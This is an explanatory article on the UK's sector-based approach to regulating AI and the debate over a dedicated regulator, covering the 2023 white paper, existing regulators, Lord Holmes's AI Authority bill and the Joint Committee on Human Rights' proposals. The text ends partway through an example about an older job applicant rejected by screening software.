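# The UK debate over a dedicated AI regulator

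## How the UK regulates AI without an AI regulator

The United Kingdom has no dedicated regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators of data protection, medicines, finance, communications and other fields apply existing laws to AI used in their fields. A Conservative government settled on this arrangement in March 2023, and Labour, in power since July 2024, has so far kept it.

### Regulators and the sectoral approach

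A regulator is a public body that enforces the law in a particular field. Its powers are usually statutory, meaning they come from an Act of Parliament, and typically let it issue guidance, demand information, investigate and impose penalties. A law can be close to useless without a regulator to enforce it. Narayan (2026) gave an example from the Industrial Revolution in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he made as minister for AI. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors.

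A country can regulate AI through a single AI regulator that covers every industry, or it can take the sectoral approach, which leaves AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. Under the sectoral approach, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. These rules apply when an organisation such as a hospital or bank uses an AI system, not when a company builds it. Ministers call this regulation "at the point of use", a phrase Narayan repeated in the Commons in May 2026, according to *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

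The European Union wrote a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, most of which applies directly in every member state. The law firm White & Case contrasts this with the UK, which declined to legislate early and gave the task of regulating AI to existing regulators.

### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament. It was a white paper, a statement of government policy that often precedes a proposed law, but she asked for no new law, at least at first. The government also ruled out a new AI regulator, which it expected to conflict with the work of existing regulators, and gave those regulators a common set of principles to apply.

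The UK government also avoided a legal definition of AI. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and left regulators to work out definitions for their own fields. Adaptivity makes outcomes hard to explain, because a system trained on data finds patterns that people may be unable to see and may do things its programmers did not foresee. Some systems also make decisions without a person's continuing control, and this autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome.

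The five principles, in the white paper's wording and with a gloss on each, are:

- Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work reliably and resist attack throughout their life, and somebody should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
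- Fairness. AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in a market.
- Accountability and governance. It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to daily use.
- Contestability and redress. People whom an AI decision harms, or puts at real risk of harm, should be able to challenge it where appropriate.

The principles are broad, and the government expected regulators to turn them into practical guidance. It accepted that they can conflict. For instance, checking an algorithm for fairness may require sensitive personal data about the people it is used to assess. The government also said that the initial framework would create no new rights or routes to redress. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software therefore has only the complaint or legal claim that existed before.

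With no single body to watch the whole field, the government gave itself that job. It listed six central functions:

- monitoring whether the framework works;
- assessing AI risks across the economy;
- looking ahead for new developments and for gaps between regulators;
- supporting "sandboxes", in which firms try out new products with regulators' help;
- educating businesses and the public;
- keeping British rules compatible with foreign ones.

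Self-driving cars show why somebody has to look for gaps in regulation. Road safety law works largely by licensing human drivers, so existing regulators lack the powers they need when software does the driving.

In February 2024, the government responded to its public consultation and reported on its progress. The response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), has the same title as the white paper. The government had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors. It announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools, conceding that some regulators were less prepared than others, and asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024.

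### The duty that never arrived

Under the 2023 plan, regulators would first apply the principles voluntarily. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles.

The duty would have been fairly light. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still have concluded that a principle required no action in its field. The duty would have applied to regulators, not to the companies that make or use AI. It still mattered, because a regulator can act only within the powers Parliament has given it, and some had told the government that they had no statutory basis for considering the principles. Ministers kept the option of dropping the duty if regulators applied the principles effectively without it.

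In its February 2024 response, the UK government acknowledged that many of those it consulted saw benefits in a duty. It kept the voluntary version for the time being and said it would keep the question "under review". The Conservatives lost office that July, and Labour has not introduced the duty either. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer was still asking for "a relatively short piece of legislation" to place the duty on existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

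The principles have no legal force of their own. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Government confirms principles-based approach to regulating AI* (2024) made this point when the response came out, and nothing since has changed it. *AI regulation in the UK*, a lawyers' guide by Bollans, Llewellyn and Lewis to the position on 1 December 2025, found no comprehensive statute on AI and traced the principles to the previous government's policy paper. A regulator cannot fine a company for being unfair in the white paper's sense, but it can act if the same conduct breaks equality or data protection law. The principles' influence comes through guidance. For example, the data protection regulator revised its advice on AI to cover fairness.

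### Which regulator applies which law

The UK therefore regulates AI almost entirely through existing statutes. Narayan defended this approach in February 2026 before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. He argued that a company's liability is the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The table lists five of the main regulators.

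| Regulator | Main law it applies to AI | What this reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | UK General Data Protection Regulation and Data Protection Act 2018 | AI that processes personal data, including automated decisions about people |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Chatbots that search the live web or form part of a service where users interact |
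| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | AI software that counts as a medical device, such as some diagnostic tools |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | AI in financial firms, for example to set insurance premiums |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Equality Act 2010 | AI that discriminates by race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic |

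One product can fall under several regulators at once. The UK government gave the example of a fictional firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software draws up shortlists from job applications. The ICO has an interest because the applications contain personal data, and the EHRC because the software may mark down applicants from groups that employers have tended not to hire. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has a role because it oversees recruitment agencies. The white paper suggested that the three could issue joint guidance, with encouragement from central government, but did not put any of them in charge.

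A product can also fall outside existing laws. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the live web nor connect users to each other, and that ministers were seeking powers to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety. They had not used them by October, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs.

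Most of this oversight happens after a product is in use. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the human rights committee, asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone deployed it. Narayan pointed to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions an organisation must meet before automating certain decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies.

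### Who has been in charge

Three prime ministers have overseen the policy since 2023:

- February 2023 to July 2024: Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published the white paper a month later. In November 2023 he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the government founded its AI Safety Institute.
- July 2024 to July 2026: Keir Starmer led a Labour government after winning the general election. It kept the sectoral approach and kept the institute too, renaming it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.
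- Since July 2026: Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister on 20 July after Starmer's resignation. Within days he had abolished DSIT.

The reorganisation moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. Online safety went to the culture department. The rest of AI policy sits in the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, which lists Narayan as minister for AI in both that department and the Cabinet Office since 20 July. His published list of duties does not include AI regulation. In 2024–25, a junior minister in DSIT was listed as responsible for both AI regulation and AISI, according to the UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital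 Government*.

The break-up of DSIT did not remove any of the regulators' statutory powers. Its effect on the central functions is less clear. The white paper had placed them inside government, and DSIT had housed the team that monitored risks across sectors, but the fact sheet does not say where that team will go. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake and argued that spreading the work over three departments would make coordination harder. That is a general complaint about Whitehall reorganisations, but it has particular force here because a system of separate regulators depends on someone at the centre to coordinate them.

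The policy has not changed, although ministers have become less sure of it. In September 2026, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). By December, the government planned to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing any dedicated law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

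### Two disputes under one name

People who call for "an AI regulator" in Britain may mean either of two quite different things.

Some critics focus on the uses of AI across the economy, such as software that shortlists job applicants, prices insurance or helps doctors read scans. They complain that too many bodies share the work of regulating these uses and that nobody coordinates it. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and find the gaps between them. He did so in a private member's bill, a type of bill that an individual MP or peer introduces and that seldom becomes law without government support. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* also called for a new regulator, after the committee had found many bodies dealing with some AI harms and none coordinating them.

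Others are talking about the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There are only a handful of these companies, and one of their models may be used in thousands of products across every sector. The MHRA can examine a diagnostic tool built on such a model, and the FCA can examine a bank's use of it. Data protection law also applies to the developer. But no British regulator is responsible for deciding whether the model itself is safe enough to release. AISI tests new models with the developers' voluntary cooperation and cannot compel them. A frontier regulator would have legal powers over the developers, including the power to delay or stop a release. Labour promised binding rules for these companies in its 2024 manifesto but, according to Rough, has not introduced the legislation.

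A government could want one of these bodies and not the other. Sunak's government came close to this position in its February 2024 response, which supported keeping existing regulators for the use of AI but set out a case for binding requirements on the developers of the most capable models. The human rights committee's proposal is harder to classify because its regulator would deal with both use and developers. The committee wants oversight of AI wherever people use it, but it also objects that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

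## The case for relying on existing regulators

Conservative and Labour ministers have defended the sectoral approach in much the same terms. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, then a junior minister in the technology and business departments, summarised the argument in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). She said that AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications, and that regulators know their own sectors, including the risks to consumers, the particular uses of AI, and the competition between established firms and new ones.

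### Why the use matters

The white paper argued that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs lighter rules than a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients, so a single set of rules for AI would be too strict for the shop or too weak for diagnosis. Risk also varies within a sector. The white paper opposed treating all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, since some systems only look for surface scratches on machinery.

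Labour adopted this reasoning with a qualification. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 23 February, Narayan (2026) applied it to the "vast majority" of AI systems, and Lloyd applied it to "most". Both wordings leave room for exceptions, most obviously frontier models.

Narayan also prefers to start from particular harms. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the privacy regulator deals with harm to privacy, whether or not AI caused it, and that he hoped the equality regulator worked the same way. As an example, he cited the gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots, which ministers found by looking at one area of harm.

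This is a good argument against uniform rules but a weaker one against a cross-sector law or regulator, because either could also sort AI by use. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses that carry heavier duties.

### What a sector regulator knows

Banking shows how existing expertise can help. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, already had rules on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a faulty mathematical model. When the financial regulators surveyed firms about AI in 2022, the firms were worried about models and data bought from other companies, and about how foreign regulators were reacting, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. The PRA took those concerns into account in its 2023 principles on model risk, which apply to any technology.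 A new AI regulator would have had to learn how banks use models before it could do the same.

Sector regulators also have to balance AI against other aims. Lloyd gave the example of energy, where a regulator may have to consider decarbonisation as well as consumers. She argued that each regulator is best placed to weigh its own statutory duties, and that consistency between sectors is not always the most important thing. Lord Holmes had asked her how the government would ensure consistency and what happens in a field with no competent regulator, but she answered only the first question.

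Regulators that know their sector may also lack expertise in AI. A medicines regulator, for example, may understand clinical trials well but have few people who can examine a neural network. Narayan accepts that regulators need new skills, and told the human rights committee that Ofcom had hired many more machine learning engineers.

### Duplication and breadth

Lloyd gave a narrower version of the white paper's warning about conflict between regulators. She said that in legal services, a single AI regulator would risk duplicating existing functions and creating uncertainty.

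She was replying to Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, who had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same field. He said that the problems AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and data storage, are exactly the same in other sectors. He wanted a single set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary, and preferably a single regulator.

A new body that writes its own rules could duplicate existing ones. The maker of recruitment software may already have to satisfy three regulators, and a fourth could give it conflicting advice. A body that only coordinated the other three might reduce the confusion. Regulating the underlying model could also remove some duplication, as oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. If the government wants AI models to resist "jailbreaking", the use of prompts that get round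 a model's safeguards, it can ask the few companies that build the models, or ask thousands of companies that use them and are less able to fix the problem. The post accepts that the sectoral approach suits many everyday uses.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords that AI will affect business, health, education, defence and the media, and that he believed it was "impossible for one AI regulator to act across all those fields". Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, agreed with him on defence, arguing that AI in warfare needs its own approach. She described an American targeting system that made 1,000 decisions an hour, too many for anyone to check the database behind them.

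Defence is probably the best example for Markham's argument, but "impossible" is too strong for the rest of the economy. The Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data in almost every industry, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination. Each can do this because it deals with one kind of harm. The difficulty Markham describes would apply to a regulator that tried to deal with every harm in every field, which is more than Lord Holmes proposes.

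### The danger of legislating early

AI changes faster than Parliament usually legislates. The white paper warned that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder for the government to respond to later advances. Narayan similarly told the human rights committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going.

The EU's experience gives this some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. But an Act can set broad duties and leave a regulator to update the details, as much of British financial regulation does. The argument for waiting also weakens over time. In March 2023 the government could reasonably say it needed to see how regulators coped, but by late 2026 it had more than three years of experience to draw on.

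Narayan has also argued that existing law is stricter than critics suppose. At the Labour conference in September 2026, he said the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that humans might be unable to control. He said the country lacked the computing infrastructure to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan had overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work may face a civil claim from the copyright owner, but this is not a ban on training. Buyers knew of nothing in English law aimed specifically at frontier models. Narayan's claim also concerns models built in Britain, while British organisations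 mostly use models from abroad.

Narayan's formal position is more cautious. That month he published an article in *The Times* setting out the government's approach. In a letter sending the article to the chair of the Commons business committee, he said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

### Independent support and its conditions

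The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, examined AI in the public sector in 2020. It concluded that the UK did not need a specific AI regulator and that every existing regulator should adapt to AI in its own field. But it also wanted a central body to advise regulators and find gaps between them. It expected the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, to fill this role and urged ministers to make it independent and give it a statutory basis, but no government did so.

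In May 2024 the Commons science committee also backed the sectoral approach, with a different condition. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing law, regulators' own efforts and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. People now disagree about whether these measures are sufficient, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights decided in September 2026 that they were not.

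The peers who defended the approach in June 2026 also disagreed about what it requires. Lord Harper, a former minister in Sunak's government, opposed a single AI regulator but wanted a short Act obliging existing regulators to adopt common principles. He wanted it passed quickly, and cited the Online Safety Act as a warning that legislation can take years. Markham defended the original plan, in which regulators would at first apply the principles without a legal duty to do so. Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, opposed any cross-sector regulator and proposed an international framework instead. Britain would develop it with the United States, base it on the free speech principles of the First Amendment, and write it into trade agreements.

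Of these three, Harper is closest to the critics. He accepts that regulators may not act consistently unless the law requires it, and disagrees with the critics mainly about whether a new institution is needed.

### Letters, money and sandboxes

Labour has tried to make the sectoral approach work without Harper's Act. On 28 January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators in sectors where they thought AI had the most potential. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (DSIT and DBT, 2026) lists them. They include the ICO, the MHRA, the FCA and the PRA, along with regulators of water, energy, aviation, schools and pensions. Ofcom, which handles online harm, and the EHRC, which handles discrimination, are not on the list.

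The template letter, Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026 and then report on progress every year. It suggested that the plans include:

- guidance on how existing rules apply to AI;
- approval processes that can handle products which change after approval, as AI software often does;
- ways to make anonymised or synthetic data available to developers;
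- sandboxes where uncertainty about the rules is holding firms back.

The annual reports should cover how the regulator has helped AI-driven growth and what barriers it still needs to remove. The letter refers to safety throughout, since adoption depends on public confidence, but it contains no request for regulators to report which harms they have found or which powers they lack. DSIT's *Request for regulators to publish an update on their strategic approach* says the Sunak government's similar request in 2024 was meant to show how regulators were carrying out the white paper.

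Two of the replies to the 2026 letters came from regulators that were evidently working on AI before ministers wrote to them. Breeden and Woods (2026), deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote on 1 April that safe AI innovation had been a focus of the Bank and the PRA for several years. Their plans for 2026 included making AI a priority in the supervision of firms, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. The data protection regulator's reply, ICO (2026), came on 29 May and reported progress on a strategy it had adopted in June 2025. Their earlier work supports the claim that capable regulators will act without a new body to direct them. It is weaker evidence about the other regulators on the list, some of which have had far less to do with AI.

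Ministers have also offered money through the AI capability fund, which pays for pilots and sandboxes. The fund is run through the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government unit set up in 2024. Lloyd gave the example of an MHRA tool that uses AI to predict how new drugs will interact with others in heart patients. The tool could help the MHRA assess drugs faster, but it would not improve the agency's ability to assess AI.

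The main legislative step is the regulating for growth bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech in May 2026. It would allow firms across the economy to test new products under relaxed rules in sandboxes. Lloyd explained that some existing laws assume a human will always be in a vehicle or crewing a ship, and may need to change before AI can do the job. In July ministers were still promising to bring the bill forward, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

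The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones feared that ministers would gain too much power to set aside Acts of Parliament, because the government's briefing notes suggested they could permanently disapply a law after a successful trial. Narayan had told the human rights committee that the government was consulting on red lines for sandboxes, and that human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property were foremost in his mind.

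### Would a regulator cost growth?

Young told the Lords that AI was one of the few growing sectors of the British economy and that the last thing it needed was more regulation. He said that Britain ranked third in the world in AI and could lose that position. He also argued that red tape favours large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over start-ups.

The point about start-ups is plausible, because understanding a new law costs a small firm about as much as a large one. But Young gave no figures, and the effect depends on whom the rules cover. A frontier regulator would deal with a handful of very large companies. Under the sectoral approach, a small firm still has to work out which of several regulators' rules apply to it.

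Supporters of legislation reply that people and businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, bases its case for legislation on this argument. It cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee calculates that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that these gains require AI to spread throughout the economy, and that this will not happen without trust.

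Blair McDougall, then a business minister, partly agreed. He told MPs in July 2026 that firms' use of AI was often "quite widespread but quite shallow", and that trust was one of the reasons, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He also said firms found the market confusing, a problem that a regulator might not solve.

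None of this evidence measures how a regulator would affect growth. The OECD figures are estimates of what AI could add, whatever the rules. The 2022 survey of financial firms comes closer. The firms saw no particular regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, even though finance is heavily regulated. This counts against the idea that regulation as such keeps firms from using AI and, at least in a sector with experienced regulators, against the claim that firms are waiting for clearer rules. But the survey predates most of today's AI products.

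Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, cited a more recent case in which the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, and Google responded by giving publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide. He took this as proof that large technology companies will not leave Britain over proportionate rules. Although it is only one case, it also shows an existing regulator using proper legal powers to change a large company's practices.

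By December 2026 ministers were emphasising another economic risk, the loss of access to American models. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a British law on frontier AI could lead to this (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He was talking about legal duties on model developers, but a body that coordinated the ICO and the FCA would give an American developer much less reason to stay away.

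## The case for an AI Authority across the whole economy

Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create the AI Authority and place duties on businesses that develop or use AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has since asked for a stronger regulator that could punish companies and take AI systems off the market. Holmes and the committee both think existing regulators leave gaps, but they differ over how much power a new regulator would need to close them.

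### What the Authority would do

The text that Holmes introduced in November 2023, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses. The first gives the Authority eleven functions. Six are close to the central functions that the white paper had kept inside government. The other five go further:

- ensuring that relevant regulators take account of AI;
- ensuring that those regulators take a consistent approach;
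- analysing gaps in regulators' responsibilities;
- coordinating a review of existing law, including product safety, privacy and consumer protection, to see whether it suits AI;
- accrediting independent auditors of AI.

When peers debated the bill in March 2024, Holmes told them he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Hansard. He said the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the unit DSIT was planning. The main change would be moving the work out of a government department. Lord Thomas, who supported the bill, thought it wrong to leave such work to a small body within a ministry, and his point looks stronger now that DSIT no longer exists.

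The bill would have the Authority approve auditors, but does not expressly let it license AI models, delay their release or withdraw them. The Authority would also have no express power to give orders to the ICO, the FCA or any other regulator, so the word "ensure" in its first two functions overstates its powers.

The bill would also put the white paper's five principles into law, but only for the Authority, which would have to "have regard" to them. It adds others, such as that AI should meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and that any burden on business should be proportionate to the benefits. The principles would not bind existing regulators, so one that disagreed with the Authority could apparently carry on as before. Lord Harper's proposed Act would instead bind existing regulators to common principles, without creating a new body.

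### Duties on business and powers for ministers

The bill would place heavier duties on businesses than on regulators. Ministers would have to make regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer. The officer would be responsible for the safe, ethical and unbiased use of AI, and for keeping bias out of the business's data as far as reasonably practicable. Holmes told peers that the role need not be a full-time job in a start-up. But the bill has no exemption for small firms, and Holmes acknowledged that its definition of AI is deliberately broad, so a corner shop that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements would seem to need an AI officer.

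Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they had used, and assure it that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright law. The regulations could define consent as opt-in or opt-out. This choice matters to writers and musicians because an opt-out rule would let developers use their work unless they objected.

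Suppliers of products involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels and a chance to refuse consent. Businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems.

The sandboxes are more restrictive than those in the government's regulating for growth bill. Firms could test products on real customers on a small scale, but would still need any authorisation the law normally requires. The clause contains no power to relax the law during a trial.

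Ministers would decide how strict the system became. They could use regulations to create criminal offences, fees and fines. They could also use them to change the Authority's functions or dissolve it, after consulting whomever they thought appropriate. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve any of these steps, so a minister could not close the Authority alone. It would still be less secure than a body whose existence and powers are set out in an Act. Ministers could also later try to use these powers to give the Authority a licensing role, although the bill does not require this.

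### A bill that keeps falling

Peers debated the bill's general principles at its second reading in March 2024. Several supported it, sometimes for quite different reasons. Thomas liked its simplicity but warned against a statutory regulator with a "vast empire". He preferred independent self-regulation backed by the courts, though by June 2026 he was leaning towards a single regulator.

One Conservative peer thought the gap analysis should go ahead even if the rest of the bill failed. He had looked in the white paper and the government's response to its consultation for a list of all British regulators and what they regulate, but found none. In education alone, he named the education department, the schools inspectorate, the exams regulator and the Office for Students, and could not tell which was looking at AI that marks pupils' work.

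The bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the July 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. Its first reading that day, a formality without debate, is the only stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). The parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, and private members' bills do not carry over into the next one. There therefore appears to be no live bill for the proposal, although Holmes could introduce one again.

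On 4 June 2026, the Lords had an hour to debate a question from Holmes about the case for cross-sector legislation. The debate was not a stage of the bill, so peers had nothing to vote on. Some of those who wanted action also wanted a longer process first. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, asked for a committee of both Houses to examine a draft bill, according to Hansard. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the Warnock committee of the 1980s, whose work on human embryology led to a dedicated fertility regulator. She doubted that individual regulators could settle the moral and social questions alone.

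### The human rights committee's stronger regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Witnesses included academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the AI minister. The committee heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that some people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress.

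The evidence is broad, and a cross-party committee weighed it. But people who answer a call for evidence on AI and human rights are likely to be worried about the subject already. The inquiry shows that serious harms occur, without measuring how often they do or how many a new regulator would have prevented.

The committee wants an AI Act with heavier duties for riskier systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 formal recommendations. They include:

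- a ban on some uses, among them subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions, with the precise list to follow a public consultation;
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- a duty on everyone in the supply chain, including developers, to look for and prevent serious risks;
- a duty to tell people when a system with significant effects on them is in use, and to explain its purpose.

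The ban would also cover AI powerful enough to escape human control, which involves the committee in the dispute over frontier models. But a law on frontier models alone would not address most of the committee's concerns. A witness at a parliamentary hearing in October 2025 said the government had described its promised bill as dealing with "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

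The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single independent body, established by statute, to oversee AI. The body would set codes of practice and transparency requirements, monitor harms, punish wrongdoing and act as the central contact for people with concerns. Rijo reports that it could also pull systems off the market. These powers would make it a regulator in the ordinary sense, whereas Holmes's Authority is closer to a coordinator with an inspection scheme.

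On 3 September 2026 Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, proposed a similar watchdog that could require audits and block the use of AI systems, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). The group wanted it to be independent of government and accountable to Parliament, which would rule out the ministerial control in Holmes's bill.

The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. But the committee regards the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the duties on developers and users.

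After the government missed its 14 November deadline for a formal response, campaigners complained to the prime minister in a letter published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The response followed on 20 November, but ministers still put international agreement ahead of a British law.

### Money, powers and gaps

Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI, none of them devoted to it. The count alone is weak evidence for a single authority, since 13 well-funded regulators with clear boundaries might do better than one. On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked three of them, Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC, what was stopping them from doing more. Their answers are in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

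The EHRC mainly wanted more money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had been frozen since 2012 at £17.1 million, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, with only a small increase expected in the coming year. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but had not done so with the EHRC.

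The other two regulators, Ofcom and the ICO, were better placed. Ofcom had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the ICO said it had the powers it needed wherever AI involved personal data, and would soon be able to compel witnesses and demand technical reports. *Computer Weekly*'s *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* later reported that several regulators saw resources as a greater obstacle than legal powers.

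This evidence favours funding existing regulators first, as Stephenson recommended. A new Authority would need its own budget and would not increase the EHRC's. Regulators have an interest in asking for more money rather than for a rival regulator, but Stephenson's figures are specific enough to take seriously.

The same witnesses also described gaps that money would not close. Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can refuse approval to a new AI product. An organisation planning high-risk use of personal data may have to consult the ICO, but the ICO has no veto. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom could not immediately think of anything that fell outside all three regulators' remits, but later in the session he said he knew of no British body that regulated false but legal content online. Parliament had chosen to leave most such content out of the Online Safety Act, so an Authority could draw attention to the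 gap but only Parliament could close it.

Stephenson gave an example from the benefits system, which she considered less well regulated than healthcare. The tax authority had used AI to look for people still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the people had not left permanently. Some might have flown out and returned by land through Northern Ireland. Holmes's gap analysis could identify this kind of weakness, but his requirements for AI officers and audits apply to businesses, so they would not cover a government department.

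Coordination between the three is uneven. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and belong to a forum of digital regulators, while the EHRC had worked with that forum on a one-off project about fairness. Breeze was open to a coordinating body as long as it delegated to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise. Baroness Chakrabarti wanted more than coordination and compared AI to medicines, which she said no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. Stephenson answered that AI "is not one thing" and ranges from facial recognition to general-purpose chatbots.

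Evidence from individual sectors is mixed too. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the FCA and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI in finance, according to Mondaq's *The UK Treasury Committee disagrees with regulators approach to artificial intelligence*. This counts against the view that regulators lack only money, since financial regulators are among the strongest in the country.

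In health, there is a case for strengthening the existing regulator instead. A national commission reported on 10 September 2026, according to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It called for stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and continuous monitoring of AI models after their release, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The MHRA had set up the commission, which may have made it unlikely to recommend a rival regulator. Still, the MHRA already has expertise in medical devices, so strengthening it is a serious alternative to creating another body.

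The public seems to support an independent AI regulator. Holmes, in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, puts support at 89%, citing 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. His briefing gives neither the question's wording nor the sample size. Support that high makes it hard to argue that voters would resent a regulator, but it does not show which kind they want. Respondents could have had in mind Holmes's coordinator, the committee's enforcer or a body that tests frontier models. Some may not have known that the ICO is already an independent regulator with powers over AI.

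### A rejected job applicant

Holmes often discusses people whom software has rejected for a job. Suppose a woman of 58 applies online for an office job and is rejected within minutes. The employer bought its screening software from another company, and the software has learned to favour applicants who resemble recent recruits, most of whom are young.

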